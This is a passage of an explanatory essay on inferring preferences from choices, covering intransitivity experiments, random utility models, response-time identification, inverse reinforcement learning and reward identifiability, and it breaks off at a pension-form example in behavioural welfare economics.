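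He tried the gambles on 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose answers suggested this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times from every pair, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. One student chose a over b 15 times out of 20, b over c 17 times, c over d 16 times and d over e 17 times, but chose e over a 17 times. The student's majority choices form a clear cycle, even though two of the 20 choices between a and b, picked at random, had about a 40 per cent chance of differing.

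Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. Random slips should have produced as many cycles in the other direction. He gave 36 other students a single session with different sets of gambles. Thirteen of them showed the cyclic pattern with the original set, but only six did when the chances of winning neighbouring gambles differed by twice as much, as expected if people ignored differences too small to see easily.

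People's choices can also form cycles when they ignore no information. The insurance buyer who compared plans goal by goal, and cubed each difference before adding them up, used all her information, and her choices still formed a cycle. Tversky proved that people who compare options this way on three or more attributes avoid cycles altogether only if a difference that is twice as large always counts exactly twice as much.

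### A different ordering on different days

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that majority cycles do not show that anyone has cyclic preferences. They imagine a student who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places on campus. She picks whichever is nearer to where she teaches that day.

| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
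|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although she ranks the places by distance every day and a ranking by distance cannot contain a cycle.

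A cycle can also appear when researchers pool the choices of different people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) examines an experiment in which 31 people chose between snacks, and finds a cycle in the pooled choices. One explanation that fits is that people rank the snacks differently and each person chooses the snack they prefer 87 per cent of the time.

Moving between orderings does not make every record possible. Suppose someone ranks A above B 90 per cent of the time, and B above C 90 per cent of the time. Each comparison fails at most 10 per cent of the time, so both hold at least 80 per cent of the time, and whenever both hold she must rank A above C. In general,

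P(A over C) ≥ P(A over B) + P(B over C) − 1.

Under the triangle inequality, the rate of choosing A over C is at most the rate of choosing A over B plus the rate of choosing B over C. For up to five options, a set of pairwise choice rates satisfies this inequality for every A, B and C exactly when some mixture of strict rankings could have produced it.

Tversky's student chose a over d nine times out of 20 and d over e 17 times, so by this rule the student should have chosen a over e at least six times. The student did so only three times. But rates based on 20 choices can differ this much from the underlying probabilities by chance. Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together and found that six of the eight students broke at least one, but only one student did so by more than chance would easily explain.

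Regenwetter and colleagues also ran the experiment again with 18 students, without selecting any for signs of cycles. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 from every pair in three sets of gambles. Only one student's choices violated the inequalities statistically significantly, in two of the three sets. To check that their test could have detected violations, they simulated data from 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that no mixture of rankings could produce. The test detected violations in about 77 per cent of them.

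This defence keeps transitivity but gives up the single stable ordering. The adviser makes no errors, so it would be a mistake to average her choices and treat the rest as noise. We could restore a stable ordering by describing her options as "the nearer place" and "the farther place", but only if we knew where she had been teaching. Her choices don't show this, though she could easily tell us, as someone with a mental-state view would suggest. A choice-based economist can report the mixture of rankings as the pattern. On the constructed-preference view, people may form a new ranking on each occasion, though the test assumes that each ranking is complete.

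The word "random" in "random utility model" obscures this disagreement. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, the random term can stand for several things, including misperception, passing changes of taste and differences between people. If the noise can take any form, the model covers both the adviser and someone who picks the wrong option by accident.

### Cycles that might be real

Birnbaum (2011) replied in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* that satisfying the triangle inequality does not show that anyone's preferences are transitive. Someone might go through the three pairs 100 times, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A in 66 rounds, and the opposite from every pair in the other 34. Every round is a cycle, but overall she has chosen A over B 66 per cent of the time, B over C 66 per cent and A over C 34 per cent. These percentages are almost exactly the adviser's,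 and they satisfy the inequality.

Birnbaum therefore wants researchers to look at whole rounds of choices and to ask each question twice in every round. He assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a round, while errors occur independently in each answer. If a person errs with probability e, their two answers to the same question differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If the answers differ 32 per cent of the time, a researcher can infer an error rate of 20 per cent.

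That error rate determines how many cycles to expect from slips alone. A person who really ranks A above B above C, and errs 20 per cent of the time, will produce a cycle in 16 per cent of rounds. But if each pair comes up twice in a round, she will produce the same cycle both times in less than 2 per cent of rounds. Someone with the same error rate whose preferences really form a cycle would repeat that cycle in about 26 per cent of rounds. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that would allow this test. Birnbaum agreed with Regenwetter and colleagues that the evidence against transitivity was underwhelming, although he rejected their way of testing transitivity.

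Other critics think the evidence is stronger. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses Tversky's experiment and four replications. It compares a model in which people ignore small differences between two gambles with one in which they weigh all the differences. For two thirds of the participants about whom the models made predictions, the best fit was a version that implies majority cycles. The paper also reports that an earlier analysis by Daniel Cavagnaro and Clintin Davis-Stober, a co-author of the 2011 paper, found strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for three of Tversky's eight students.

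Part of the disagreement arises because 20 choices per pair provide little evidence. Ranyard and colleagues report that, for five of the six students with majority cycles, a model that obeys weak stochastic transitivity and a model that violates it both fit the data well. A test that takes transitivity as its null hypothesis will therefore fail to reject it, but a comparison of the two models may still favour the one that violates it.

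Response times offer further evidence. People usually take longer to choose between options they value about equally, and noise is most likely to change these choices. If noise caused the cycles, most cycles should therefore include at least one slow choice. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) found that 54 per cent of the cycles in one existing experiment, and 90 per cent in another, consisted entirely of fast choices. They then derive a stricter test and conclude that a substantial share of the violations cannot be explained by any model combining transitive preferences with noise.

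This is the strongest evidence against the noisy-preference view, but it assumes that a fast choice reflects a clear preference. Someone who follows a quick rule, such as taking the bigger prize whenever the chances of winning look similar, may choose fast without caring much which gamble she gets. Her cycles would not be noise, but no preference ordering would fit them. On the choice-based view, she has a regular pattern of choice but not a preference ordering. On the mental-state view, the cycle might be in her preferences or only in how she chooses. Such cycles fit Krantz's view best, since he expected people with several goals to use rules that need not produce a ranking.

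### Changing answers on purpose

The experiments described so far separate the repetitions so that people do not notice them. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, also asked some questions several times in a row and told participants so. In a later overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), they report that 71 per cent of participants still gave different answers, and that those who switched when the repetitions were separated tended also to switch when they were consecutive. Some participants paid to have the choice randomised.

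People who have just answered a question and know it is being repeated are unlikely to change their answer through a lapse of attention. Participants switched almost only on questions where neither option was clearly better. This is consistent with the noisy-preference view, since people lose little by varying their answers when two options are nearly tied. But that view does not explain why people would pay for a coin toss, which someone who is nearly indifferent has no reason to do.

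Nadia, who could not rank a laboratory job against a school job, might have a reason to choose at random. One of her two utility functions gave the laboratory 6 and the school 3, and the other reversed these scores. Suppose she is cautious and judges each prospect by the lower of its two expected scores. Both jobs then score 3. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 4.5 on either function, so she would rather toss the coin than take either job. With the figures used earlier, she would prefer the coin toss at every laboratory salary between £37,000 and £43,000, exactly the range in which she could not rank the jobs.

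Someone who maximises the expectation of a single utility function would never strictly prefer the toss, because its expected utility lies between those of the two jobs. Near-indifference would explain her willingness to toss only over a narrow range. In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, varied the other step by step, and let people randomise at each step. Most people randomised in most questions, over ranges the researchers call "very large".

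The wish to randomise also appears outside choices between lotteries. *Deliberately Stochastic* describes work by Nadja Dwenger and colleagues, who found that many people chose a lottery between two allocations rather than picking one themselves. They found similar patterns among applicants to German universities, who had to submit several rankings of the same places.

None of this establishes that people randomise because they are torn, as Nadia is. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* reports an experiment designed to separate the explanations. Incomplete preferences and a taste for mixtures as such each accounted for only a small share of the mixing, and ordinary variability in choice explained most of it. People who ask for a mixture may therefore be no more certain about that answer than about their others.

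If people switch on purpose, an observer is wrong to count their less frequent answers as errors. When an experimenter will pay out one answer picked at random, someone who answers A twice and B once is choosing a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Proponents of the choice-based view can explain this by treating mixtures as options in their own right, and proponents of the mental-state view by attributing a stable wish to hedge. On either view, the person violates the independence axiom if she strictly prefers the mixture to both A and B.

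### Taking a choice back

Another way to find out whether a choice was an error is to ask the person who made it. Tversky interviewed the participants in a second experiment, in which students chose between college applicants. None had realised that their choices were cyclic, and a few emphatically denied it and asked to see the record. One who saw it replied, "I must have made a mistake somewhere." But when Tversky explained the rule of ignoring small differences, the same student called it "a reasonable way to make choices". He seems to have approved of both transitivity and a rule that violates it.

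Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, made this kind of questioning systematic. Participants first reported, with money at stake, which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The list included six standard axioms and some control rules, meant to identify people who would endorse anything. Sixty per cent selected all six standard axioms, and nearly two thirds selected none of the control rules. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke an axiom they had endorsed, Nielsen and Rehbeck pointed out the conflict and let them reconsider.

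Many people changed their lottery choices to satisfy the axiom, which is good evidence that they regarded the original choices as mistakes. This fits the noisy-preference view better than most of the results on randomising do. It is also a reason to doubt Krantz's claim that a transitive ordering is not a norm, at least for people who want to follow that norm.

Endorsing an axiom is still weaker evidence of a person's preferences than endorsing a particular ordering, because two people can both want their choices to be transitive and repair the same cycle in different places. If someone had no settled ranking of the lotteries beforehand, reconsidering may have created one, as the constructed-preference view would predict. A choice-based economist has a different problem, because the first and second answers are both choices, and favouring the second means relying on something else, such as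 the person's opinion of what she did.

The questioning may also pressure people. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) compares Nielsen and Rehbeck's method, which starts with abstract axioms, with one that confronts people directly with their own choices, and notes that both involve some education or "preaching". But when Slovic and Tversky presented participants with explicit arguments for the axioms of rational choice in 1974, many kept violating those axioms.

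### Mistakes that look like tastes

So far, "error" has mostly meant something that varies from one occasion to the next, which an observer with enough choices could average out. But people might also misjudge the same kind of option in the same direction every time, and this would look just like a stable preference.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, looked for mistakes of this kind in choices about risk. Many people value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, and a 90 per cent chance at less than its average of $22.50. The usual explanation among economists is that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Oprea asked people to value both these lotteries and risk-free "mirrors" of them. The mirror of the first lottery paid $2.50 for certain, but described the payment in pieces, as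 boxes of money, so people had to work out the amount.

People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. Anyone who wants more money should value a guaranteed $2.50 at $2.50, so a higher valuation must be a mistake. People who made larger mistakes about the mirrors also tended to show the pattern more strongly with lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what looks like an attitude to risk is a response to the difficulty of working out what an option is worth.

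Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on the paper, attributed its results to a confusing experiment. Three quarters of the participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. This group valued an option below a plainly worse one five to ten times as often as participants in earlier studies. The remaining quarter mostly valued each mirror at the amount it paid.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that his result still holds in that remaining quarter using the mean valuation instead of the median, which he said describes these data badly. To see why the choice matters, suppose 60 per cent of people value every mirror correctly and the rest name a random amount between $0 and $25, which averages $12.50.

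| Mirror | Correct value | Median answer | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $2.50 | $6.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $22.50 | $18.50 |

The median suggests that people value mirrors correctly. The mean shows the familiar pattern of overvaluing small shares and undervaluing large ones, although nobody in the example has that tendency. Noise alone produces the pattern, because wrong answers are nearly always too high when the true value is very low and too low when it is very high. The two sides disagree about whether the noise comes from misunderstood instructions or from the difficulty of the valuation.

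A later critique, *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, supports the first explanation. It reports that 55 per cent of participants valued 90 boxes of $25 less than 10 such boxes, while the others gave values much closer to the correct ones. Complicated arithmetic is unlikely to explain so large a mistake, so Oprea's experiment is weak evidence that attitudes to risk in general are miscalculations. In *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, a response to a blog post about the dispute, Oprea adds that he was questioning what the usual theory describes, not rejecting it as a description of how people choose.

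Even so, the mirrors show why it is risky to infer tastes from valuations. An economist who saw only the average answers in the table, and believed the options were lotteries, could have fitted a utility model with probability weights and mistaken it for a description of people's attitudes to risk. A choice-based economist would accept the model as long as it kept predicting the answers. On the mental-state view, a person who overvalues a mirror has a false belief about what it pays, as Sam had a false belief about her spoonful of wasabi, and her valuation reveals no taste. A defender of the noisy-preference view can also call the valuation an error, but has to give up the assumption that errors cancel out. If people instead construct a value using a rough shortcut, that value may change once someone does the multiplication for them.

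## What choice data can identify in principle

Tversky's student made only 20 choices from each pair, and a larger experiment would settle much of the argument about whether the cycle was real. Other questions would remain open even if an observer could watch someone choose from every possible menu any number of times. Economists say that a kind of data identifies a preference if an unlimited amount of it would rule out all other preferences.

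### Noise of unknown shape

A commuter takes the bus (X) on 70 per cent of mornings and the train (Y) on the rest. The logit model would put the bus ahead by 0.85, but only because it assumes a particular shape for the noise. Suppose that on most mornings the bus suits her slightly better, and that when she is in a hurry the train suits her far better. The value of X minus the value of Y is +1 with probability 0.7 and about −5.67 with probability 0.3. She always takes whichever is better that morning, so she takes the bus 70 per cent of the time. But the average difference is

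0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−5.67) ≈ −1.

On average the bus is worth less to her than the train, so she would lose more if the city closed the train service than if it closed the bus service.

Watching her for a million mornings would measure the 70 per cent very precisely, but it would not reveal how large the differences in value are. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove in *Time Will Tell* that if the noise can have any shape, choice rates never reveal which of two options has the higher average value. (They consider only smooth distributions without gaps, but blurring the two values in the example would make it fit.) Even someone who took the bus 99 per cent of the time could value the train more on average, if the train's advantage on the remaining mornings were more than 99 times the bus's advantage on the others.

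The usual remedy is to assume that the noise is symmetric around its average, so that the option someone chooses more often always has the higher average value. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues give a natural case where this assumption fails. Someone chooses between $1 for certain and a one-in-20 chance of $20. Her utility for m dollars is m^α, and α varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 as her attitude to risk changes. She gambles only when α is above 1, which is 40 per cent of the time. Yet the gamble's average utility is about 0.05 higher than that of the sure $1, because its advantage when she gambles is as large as 2.31, while its disadvantage is never more than 0.83.

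That result depends on how we compare one mood with another. The formula m^α gives the certain dollar a utility of 1 in every mood. We could instead rescale her utilities so that $20 always has a utility of 1. She would make the same choices in every mood, but the certain dollar would now have the higher average utility, again by about 0.05. A choice-based economist may conclude that such averages are not useful and go by her majority choices instead. This would settle the commuter's case in favour of the bus, but it would not help the city decide which service to close.

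### What response times add

The time people take to choose might reveal how much more they value one option than another, which choices alone do not, since close choices are usually slower. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger difference in value at the moment of choice always means a quicker choice, and that the same rule applies whichever option is valued more.

Let p be the probability that she chooses X. Let F_X(t) be the share of her choices of X that take at most t seconds, and F_Y(t) the same for her choices of Y. Their theorem is that if

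(1 − p) × F_Y(t) ≤ p × F_X(t) for every t,

then the average value of X is at least as high as that of Y, whatever the shape of the noise. In words, whatever deadline we set, she must have chosen X within it at least as often as Y.

The proof uses the fact that the choices she makes within a given deadline are those in which the difference was larger than some amount. If the condition holds at every deadline, then for any amount, X beats Y by more than that amount at least as often as the reverse. Y's large advantages are therefore matched by equally large advantages of X, so the average difference cannot favour Y.

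Suppose the commuter takes six seconds to decide when the difference is 1, and about one second when it is 5.67.

| Deadline | Has chosen the bus | Has chosen the train |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 0% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 70% | 30% |

The condition fails at three seconds, so the theorem does not rank the bus above the train. It does not rank the train above the bus either, because the train is behind at ten seconds. Neither ranking would be justified, because an observer can tell that her quick choices reflect larger differences, but not how much larger. If they reflected a difference of 2 instead of 5.67, her choices and response times could be the same, but the average would favour the bus by 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

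If she had been slower when choosing the train, the theorem would have pointed to a preference for the bus. It could do so even if she had been somewhat faster when choosing the train. Suppose she made 60 per cent of her train choices within two seconds, but only 30 per cent of her bus choices. By then she would have chosen the train on 18 per cent of all mornings and the bus on 21 per cent, which meets the condition at that deadline.

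If the noise is symmetric, the condition always holds for the option with the higher average value. It also holds in the drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to describe a person who gathers evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. An economist who believes in the logit model can therefore use the condition and lose nothing if the model is correct.

With stronger assumptions, we can also use response times to predict choices nobody has observed. Suppose the noise has the same symmetric distribution for every pair, though we don't know its shape. Someone chooses X over Z 90 per cent of the time and Y over Z 70 per cent of the time, and has never chosen between X and Y. We first find the time within which she makes 1 ÷ (2 × 0.7), or about 71 per cent, of her choices of Y over Z. Say it is four seconds. If she makes 80 per cent of her choices of X over Z within that time,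 we can predict that she will choose X over Y 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time. The logit model would predict 79 per cent from the two choice frequencies, so the response times would already be evidence against it.

Economists have begun to use methods based on response times. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) applies one to an experiment on choices over time, and finds that response times help predict choices and change the estimates. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) extends the approach to other yes-or-no answers, and describes work by Liu and Netzer that uses response times to test assumptions about happiness surveys.

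All this assumes that easier choices are quicker. Experiments support the assumption for simple judgements, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for choices between colours and between gambles. But habits also affect speed. Suppose the commuter boards the bus without thinking, and takes the train only after remembering that she has an early meeting. Her choices of the train will be slow, so the theorem will tend to imply that she prefers the bus, however much the train matters to her on those mornings. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, with only two options, any combination of choice rates and response times fits some model in which easier choices are quicker, so the data could never expose this mistake.

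### What people want and how they pursue it

The commuter always took whichever option was better at the time. An observer who cannot assume even that must infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the observer cannot separate the two from behaviour alone.

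Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function and a planner. The reward function represents what she wants by giving a number to every action in every situation. The planner, which includes all her biases and mistakes, turns those wants into behaviour. Together they determine her policy, which specifies what she would do in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the observer already knows the whole policy, so he can learn nothing more by watching her.

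An observer who knows a person's policy still can't work out their reward function, because for every reward function there is some planner that would turn it into the same policy. If Eve takes lobster over steak and steak over salad, her choices are compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner.

| Explanation | What Eve wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Lobster most, salad least | Takes what she wants most |
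| Anti-rational | Salad most, lobster least | Takes what she wants least |
| Habit | Nothing in particular | Works down a fixed list |

The anti-rational explanation is true of Rubinstein and Salant's unlucky chooser. Observing more of Eve's choices can't rule it out for her, since all three explanations predict the same choice from every menu. Asking her doesn't help either if her answers are part of the behaviour to be explained, because an Eve who gets everything backwards would also say she loves lobster.

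The explanations disagree about what is good for Eve. A host who wants to please her should serve lobster if she is rational and salad if she is anti-rational. A helper who knows nothing about the planner has no safe strategy either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best possible outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

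Scientists often prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a thing by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more short step, applying the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some absurd pairs are hardly more complicated than the policy. One has a reward of 0 for every action and a planner that follows the policy regardless. Another has a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. Each adds only a few lines to the program for the policy, so both are among the simplest pairs that produce it.

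We also can't tell wants from their opposites by choosing the simplest description. We can describe Eve as scoring lobster 3, steak 2 and salad 1 and choosing the option with the highest score, or as scoring lobster 1, steak 2 and salad 3 and choosing the one with the lowest. The two descriptions are equally long. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other measures of simplicity, such as those that penalise slow programs, don't solve the problem either.

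One step of their argument is informal. They think a reasonable account of a person, one that matches human judgements about what she wants and where she goes wrong, is much more complicated than the absurd pairs. It would have to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds. This is good evidence that a reasonable account is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If people's brains do contain something like wants and a procedure for pursuing them, the shortest program for their behaviour might include both. The reasonable account would then be about as simple as the absurd ones, and simplicity would still not single it out.

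This argument does not rule out most uses of simplicity in physics, even though physicists too could replace any theory with a bare list of events. Physicists mostly use simplicity to choose between theories that make different predictions, so later observations can correct a bad choice. No later observation of Eve's behaviour could correct a wrong choice between the three explanations.

A more promising reply is that psychologists know a good deal about how people plan. People forget things, give too much weight to the near future and look only a few steps ahead, but hardly anyone systematically pursues what they want least. Evans and colleagues, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, have inferred both preferences and biases of this kind from the same behaviour. If we consider only planners that resemble people in these ways, observations can rule out many reward functions.

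Armstrong and Mindermann agree that we need such restrictions, which they call normative assumptions because they cannot come from observed behaviour alone. When Ariely and his colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay, they could call this a bias only because they assumed, uncontroversially, that people don't want their spending to match their social security numbers. On Armstrong and Mindermann's account, humans understand one another as well as they do because they share many such assumptions.

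Psychology deals well with extreme cases but less well with ordinary ones. A functionalist can exclude the anti-rational Eve by definition, since a state that steers her away from salad whenever she could have something else does not play the role of a desire for salad. Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware and takes no pleasure in it, is harder to classify. He may want the kitchenware, or his planner may fail him in kitchen shops. Psychologists know of people who want odd things and of people who act against their own wishes. To tell which is true of Adam, they would have to rely on signs such as his regret and assume something about how regret relates to what he wants.

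Evidence from inside the person could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is playing very confidently. Only one very unlikely hand could beat hers. She calls, which ends the round, and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has judged from the cards that Bob's hand is probably worse. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he has the winning hand. Calling serves either aim, even though the two are opposites.

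If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above a half. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. We would still have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" stands for that. With a human brain, researchers would first have to find out which activity represents winning and which represents losing.

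### Liking the run or liking the result

Suppose an observer knows what a person believes, how much she discounts the future, and that she is rational apart from logit noise. He may still be unable to tell what she wants if her choices today affect her situation tomorrow. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys this problem in econometrics and in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour.

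Each month, Kate either goes running or doesn't. If she runs, she will be fit next month, and if she doesn't, she will be unfit. She knows this, and a reward next month is worth 0.9 times as much to her as the same reward now. The long-run value of running is the reward she gets from it this month plus 0.9 times the value of starting next month fit. The long-run value of not running is calculated the same way, except that she starts next month unfit.

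Kate runs in 71 per cent of months, whether or not she is fit. Under the logit formula, the long-run value of running is therefore higher than that of not running by ln(0.71 ÷ 0.29), or about 0.9. We can infer this difference from her behaviour, but not how much of it comes from the running itself and how much from being fit. Each column of the table gives a set of monthly rewards that would produce exactly this behaviour.

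| Kate's month | Enjoys running | Enjoys being fit | Dislikes running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit, runs | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Fit, doesn't run | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unfit, runs | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Unfit, doesn't run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Kate enjoys running, she gets 0.9 from it and doesn't care whether she is fit. If she enjoys being fit, she gets 0 from running itself, but being fit next month is worth 1 to her, or 0.9 now. If she dislikes running, she loses 0.9 from it, but being fit next month is worth 2, or 1.8 now, so her net gain is again 0.9.

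There are infinitely many other possibilities. Attach any number h to each state, here to being fit and to being unfit. If r is a reward function that fits Kate's behaviour, then so is

r′(state, action) = r(state, action) + 0.9 × h(next state) − h(state).

We can turn the rewards of a Kate who enjoys running into those of a Kate who enjoys being fit by setting h to −1 for fit and 0 for unfit. If we use −2 for fit instead, we get a Kate who dislikes running. All three behave the same way because the formula subtracts next month what it adds this month, once we allow for discounting. Over her whole life, the changes add up to an amount that depends only on the h of her starting state, which her choices can't affect.

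(When the next state is uncertain, the formula uses the average of h over the states that might follow.)

However rich the data, behaviour determines rewards only up to exactly this family of changes, according to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states and actions to much more general ones, where the data also leave open the rewards for actions the person never takes. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates an earlier result in a way that shows how much is left open. For every assumption about how valuable each state is to the person, exactly one reward function fits her behaviour.

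Rawat and Rust point out that one reward function always fits perfectly. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. Kate's reward would be about −0.34 for running and −1.24 for not running. This function makes every state equally valuable, so it describes her as if she had no reason to think about next month. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's reward for following the policy, it only restates what she does.

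The differences between the columns matter when something changes how Kate's actions affect her future. Suppose a pill keeps her fit whether or not she runs. If she enjoys running, she will still run in 71 per cent of months. If she enjoys only being fit, she will run in half of them, because she is now indifferent between running and not running. If she dislikes running, she will run in 29 per cent.

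### Getting a single answer

An observer can get a single answer by assuming that he already knows the reward for one action in every state. Econometricians call that action an anchor action. If he assumes that not running is always worth 0 to Kate, only the rewards in the "enjoys running" column are consistent with her choices. He could instead assume that her rewards depend only on whether she is fit. Then only the rewards in the "enjoys being fit" column are consistent with her choices, apart from a constant that can be added to all of them without changing what she chooses.

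Either assumption identifies Kate's rewards, but the two give different answers. Her past behaviour fits both perfectly, so the observer can't use it to tell which is wrong. If he uses the anchor but Kate dislikes running, he will predict that she runs in 71 per cent of months once she has the pill, when the true figure is 29 per cent. Rawat and Rust therefore call the assumption "far from innocuous".

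An anchor is sometimes easy to defend. Rawat and Rust describe work by Lee and colleagues on people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can stop at any point, and she then plausibly gets nothing more from the story, now or later. Setting the value of stopping to 0 lets researchers separate how much she gets from the current episode from how much she looks forward to the next ones. Not running is a poor anchor for Kate, because a month on the sofa may be pleasant, and more pleasant when she is fit.

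Another way to get a single answer is to observe behaviour under different conditions. Kate's behaviour with the pill would show which column is right. The behaviour of a less patient person, who had the same rewards as Kate but valued next month only half as much as this one, might too. The table shows how often each of them would run.

| Rewards | Kate | Kate with the pill | Less patient person |
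|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys running | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Enjoys being fit | 71% | 50% | 62% |
| Dislikes running | 71% | 29% | 52% |

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when two sets of observed behaviour are enough to identify the rewards up to an added constant. The observer builds a matrix from the discount factors and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. If there are n states, the two sets are enough exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. Kate's choices with and without the pill meet this condition, as long as the observer sees what she does in both states.

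The observer has to assume that rewards stay the same from one set of observations to the other. If Kate takes the pill, running may become more enjoyable because she no longer has to do it. With two people, he has to assume that they want the same things, which he may have no way of checking. He also needs to know how much each of them discounts the future.

Not every change of conditions is informative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) illustrates this with two small grids that have the same features in different layouts. A reward function learned from the first grid also works in the second, but one learned only from the second can fail in the first.

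Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the rewards from choices, however many people are observed, if part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else in it, including what the person does. Suppose Kate gets an extra reward of 5 in every sunny month, whatever she does. She can't make the sun shine, so the extra reward doesn't affect her choices and can't be inferred from them. The same is true of Hausman's voters, who have preferences between outcomes that no single voter can bring about. To learn from choices how much Kate likes sunshine, an observer would have to give her some control over how much of it she gets, for example by letting her choose between homes in a sunny and a rainy town.

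Restricting what the person might care about also helps. Rolland and colleagues consider rewards that are a weighted sum of a few known features, such as minutes of exercise and resting heart rate. Having fewer features makes their weights easier to identify. But if Kate runs mainly to see her friends, and the features don't include seeing friends, the weights will be wrong.

Often an observer doesn't need to identify the rewards. Suppose the city pays Kate each month that she runs, and the payment is worth an extra 0.5 to her. All three columns then predict that she will run in 80 per cent of months. The ambiguity does not matter here because the payment changes her rewards directly, without changing how her actions affect her fitness. Rawat and Rust report that other economists have found classes of predictions that the ambiguity does not affect. Unidentified rewards are therefore a problem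 for predicting the effect of a pill, but not of the payment.

So far the observer has also known what Kate believes. Economists usually justify this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. If the observer knows the rewards instead, he can sometimes work out the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further restrictions, the observer can then infer from players' serves how they think each serve direction affects their chances of winning. Recovering both beliefs and rewards from the same serves would be much harder.

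Finally, real data are finite, and no experiment may be able to identify a preference that unlimited data would. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) study someone who chooses from a series of pairs and never makes errors. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and she always prefers the larger. If an experimenter saw her choose from every pair of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, and knew that her preferences had no sudden jumps, he could conclude that she likes 1 at least as much as 0. But after any finite number of these pairs, some preference ordering without jumps would still fit all her choices and rank 0 above 1. An unlucky experimenter who picked an ordering that fit after each new choice could get closer and closer to concluding that she is indifferent between all the options.

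Chambers and his colleagues show that the problem goes away, under some further conditions, if the experimenter considers only orderings that rank more above less. Every such ordering that fits the data then gets closer to hers as she makes more choices. Utility functions are sure to approach hers only if they are carefully selected. It is reasonable to assume that more is better for money or groceries, but there is no similar assumption for schools, which different families rank differently. The theorem also assumes that the person has a complete ordering, so it doesn't apply to someone like Nadia, who has none.

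## Inferring welfare and human values from behaviour

An employer who sets up a pension scheme has to decide what happens to staff who leave the form unchanged, even if no one has identified their preferences. Their past choices may be her only evidence. Economists in the field of behavioural welfare economics study such decisions. They try to judge what is good for people by those people's own standards, even when their choices conflict.

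### A tick on a form

Suppose Priya's pension form lets her save nothing, save 6 per cent of her pay in a cheap fund, or save 6 per cent in an expensive fund that holds exactly the same shares. If the form arrives with "nothing" or the cheap fund already ticked, she leaves it as it is. If the expensive fund is ticked, she switches to the cheap one. When the scheme offers only two of these options, she always chooses the cheap fund over the expensive one, but she keeps whichever option is ticked when the choice is between saving and not saving.

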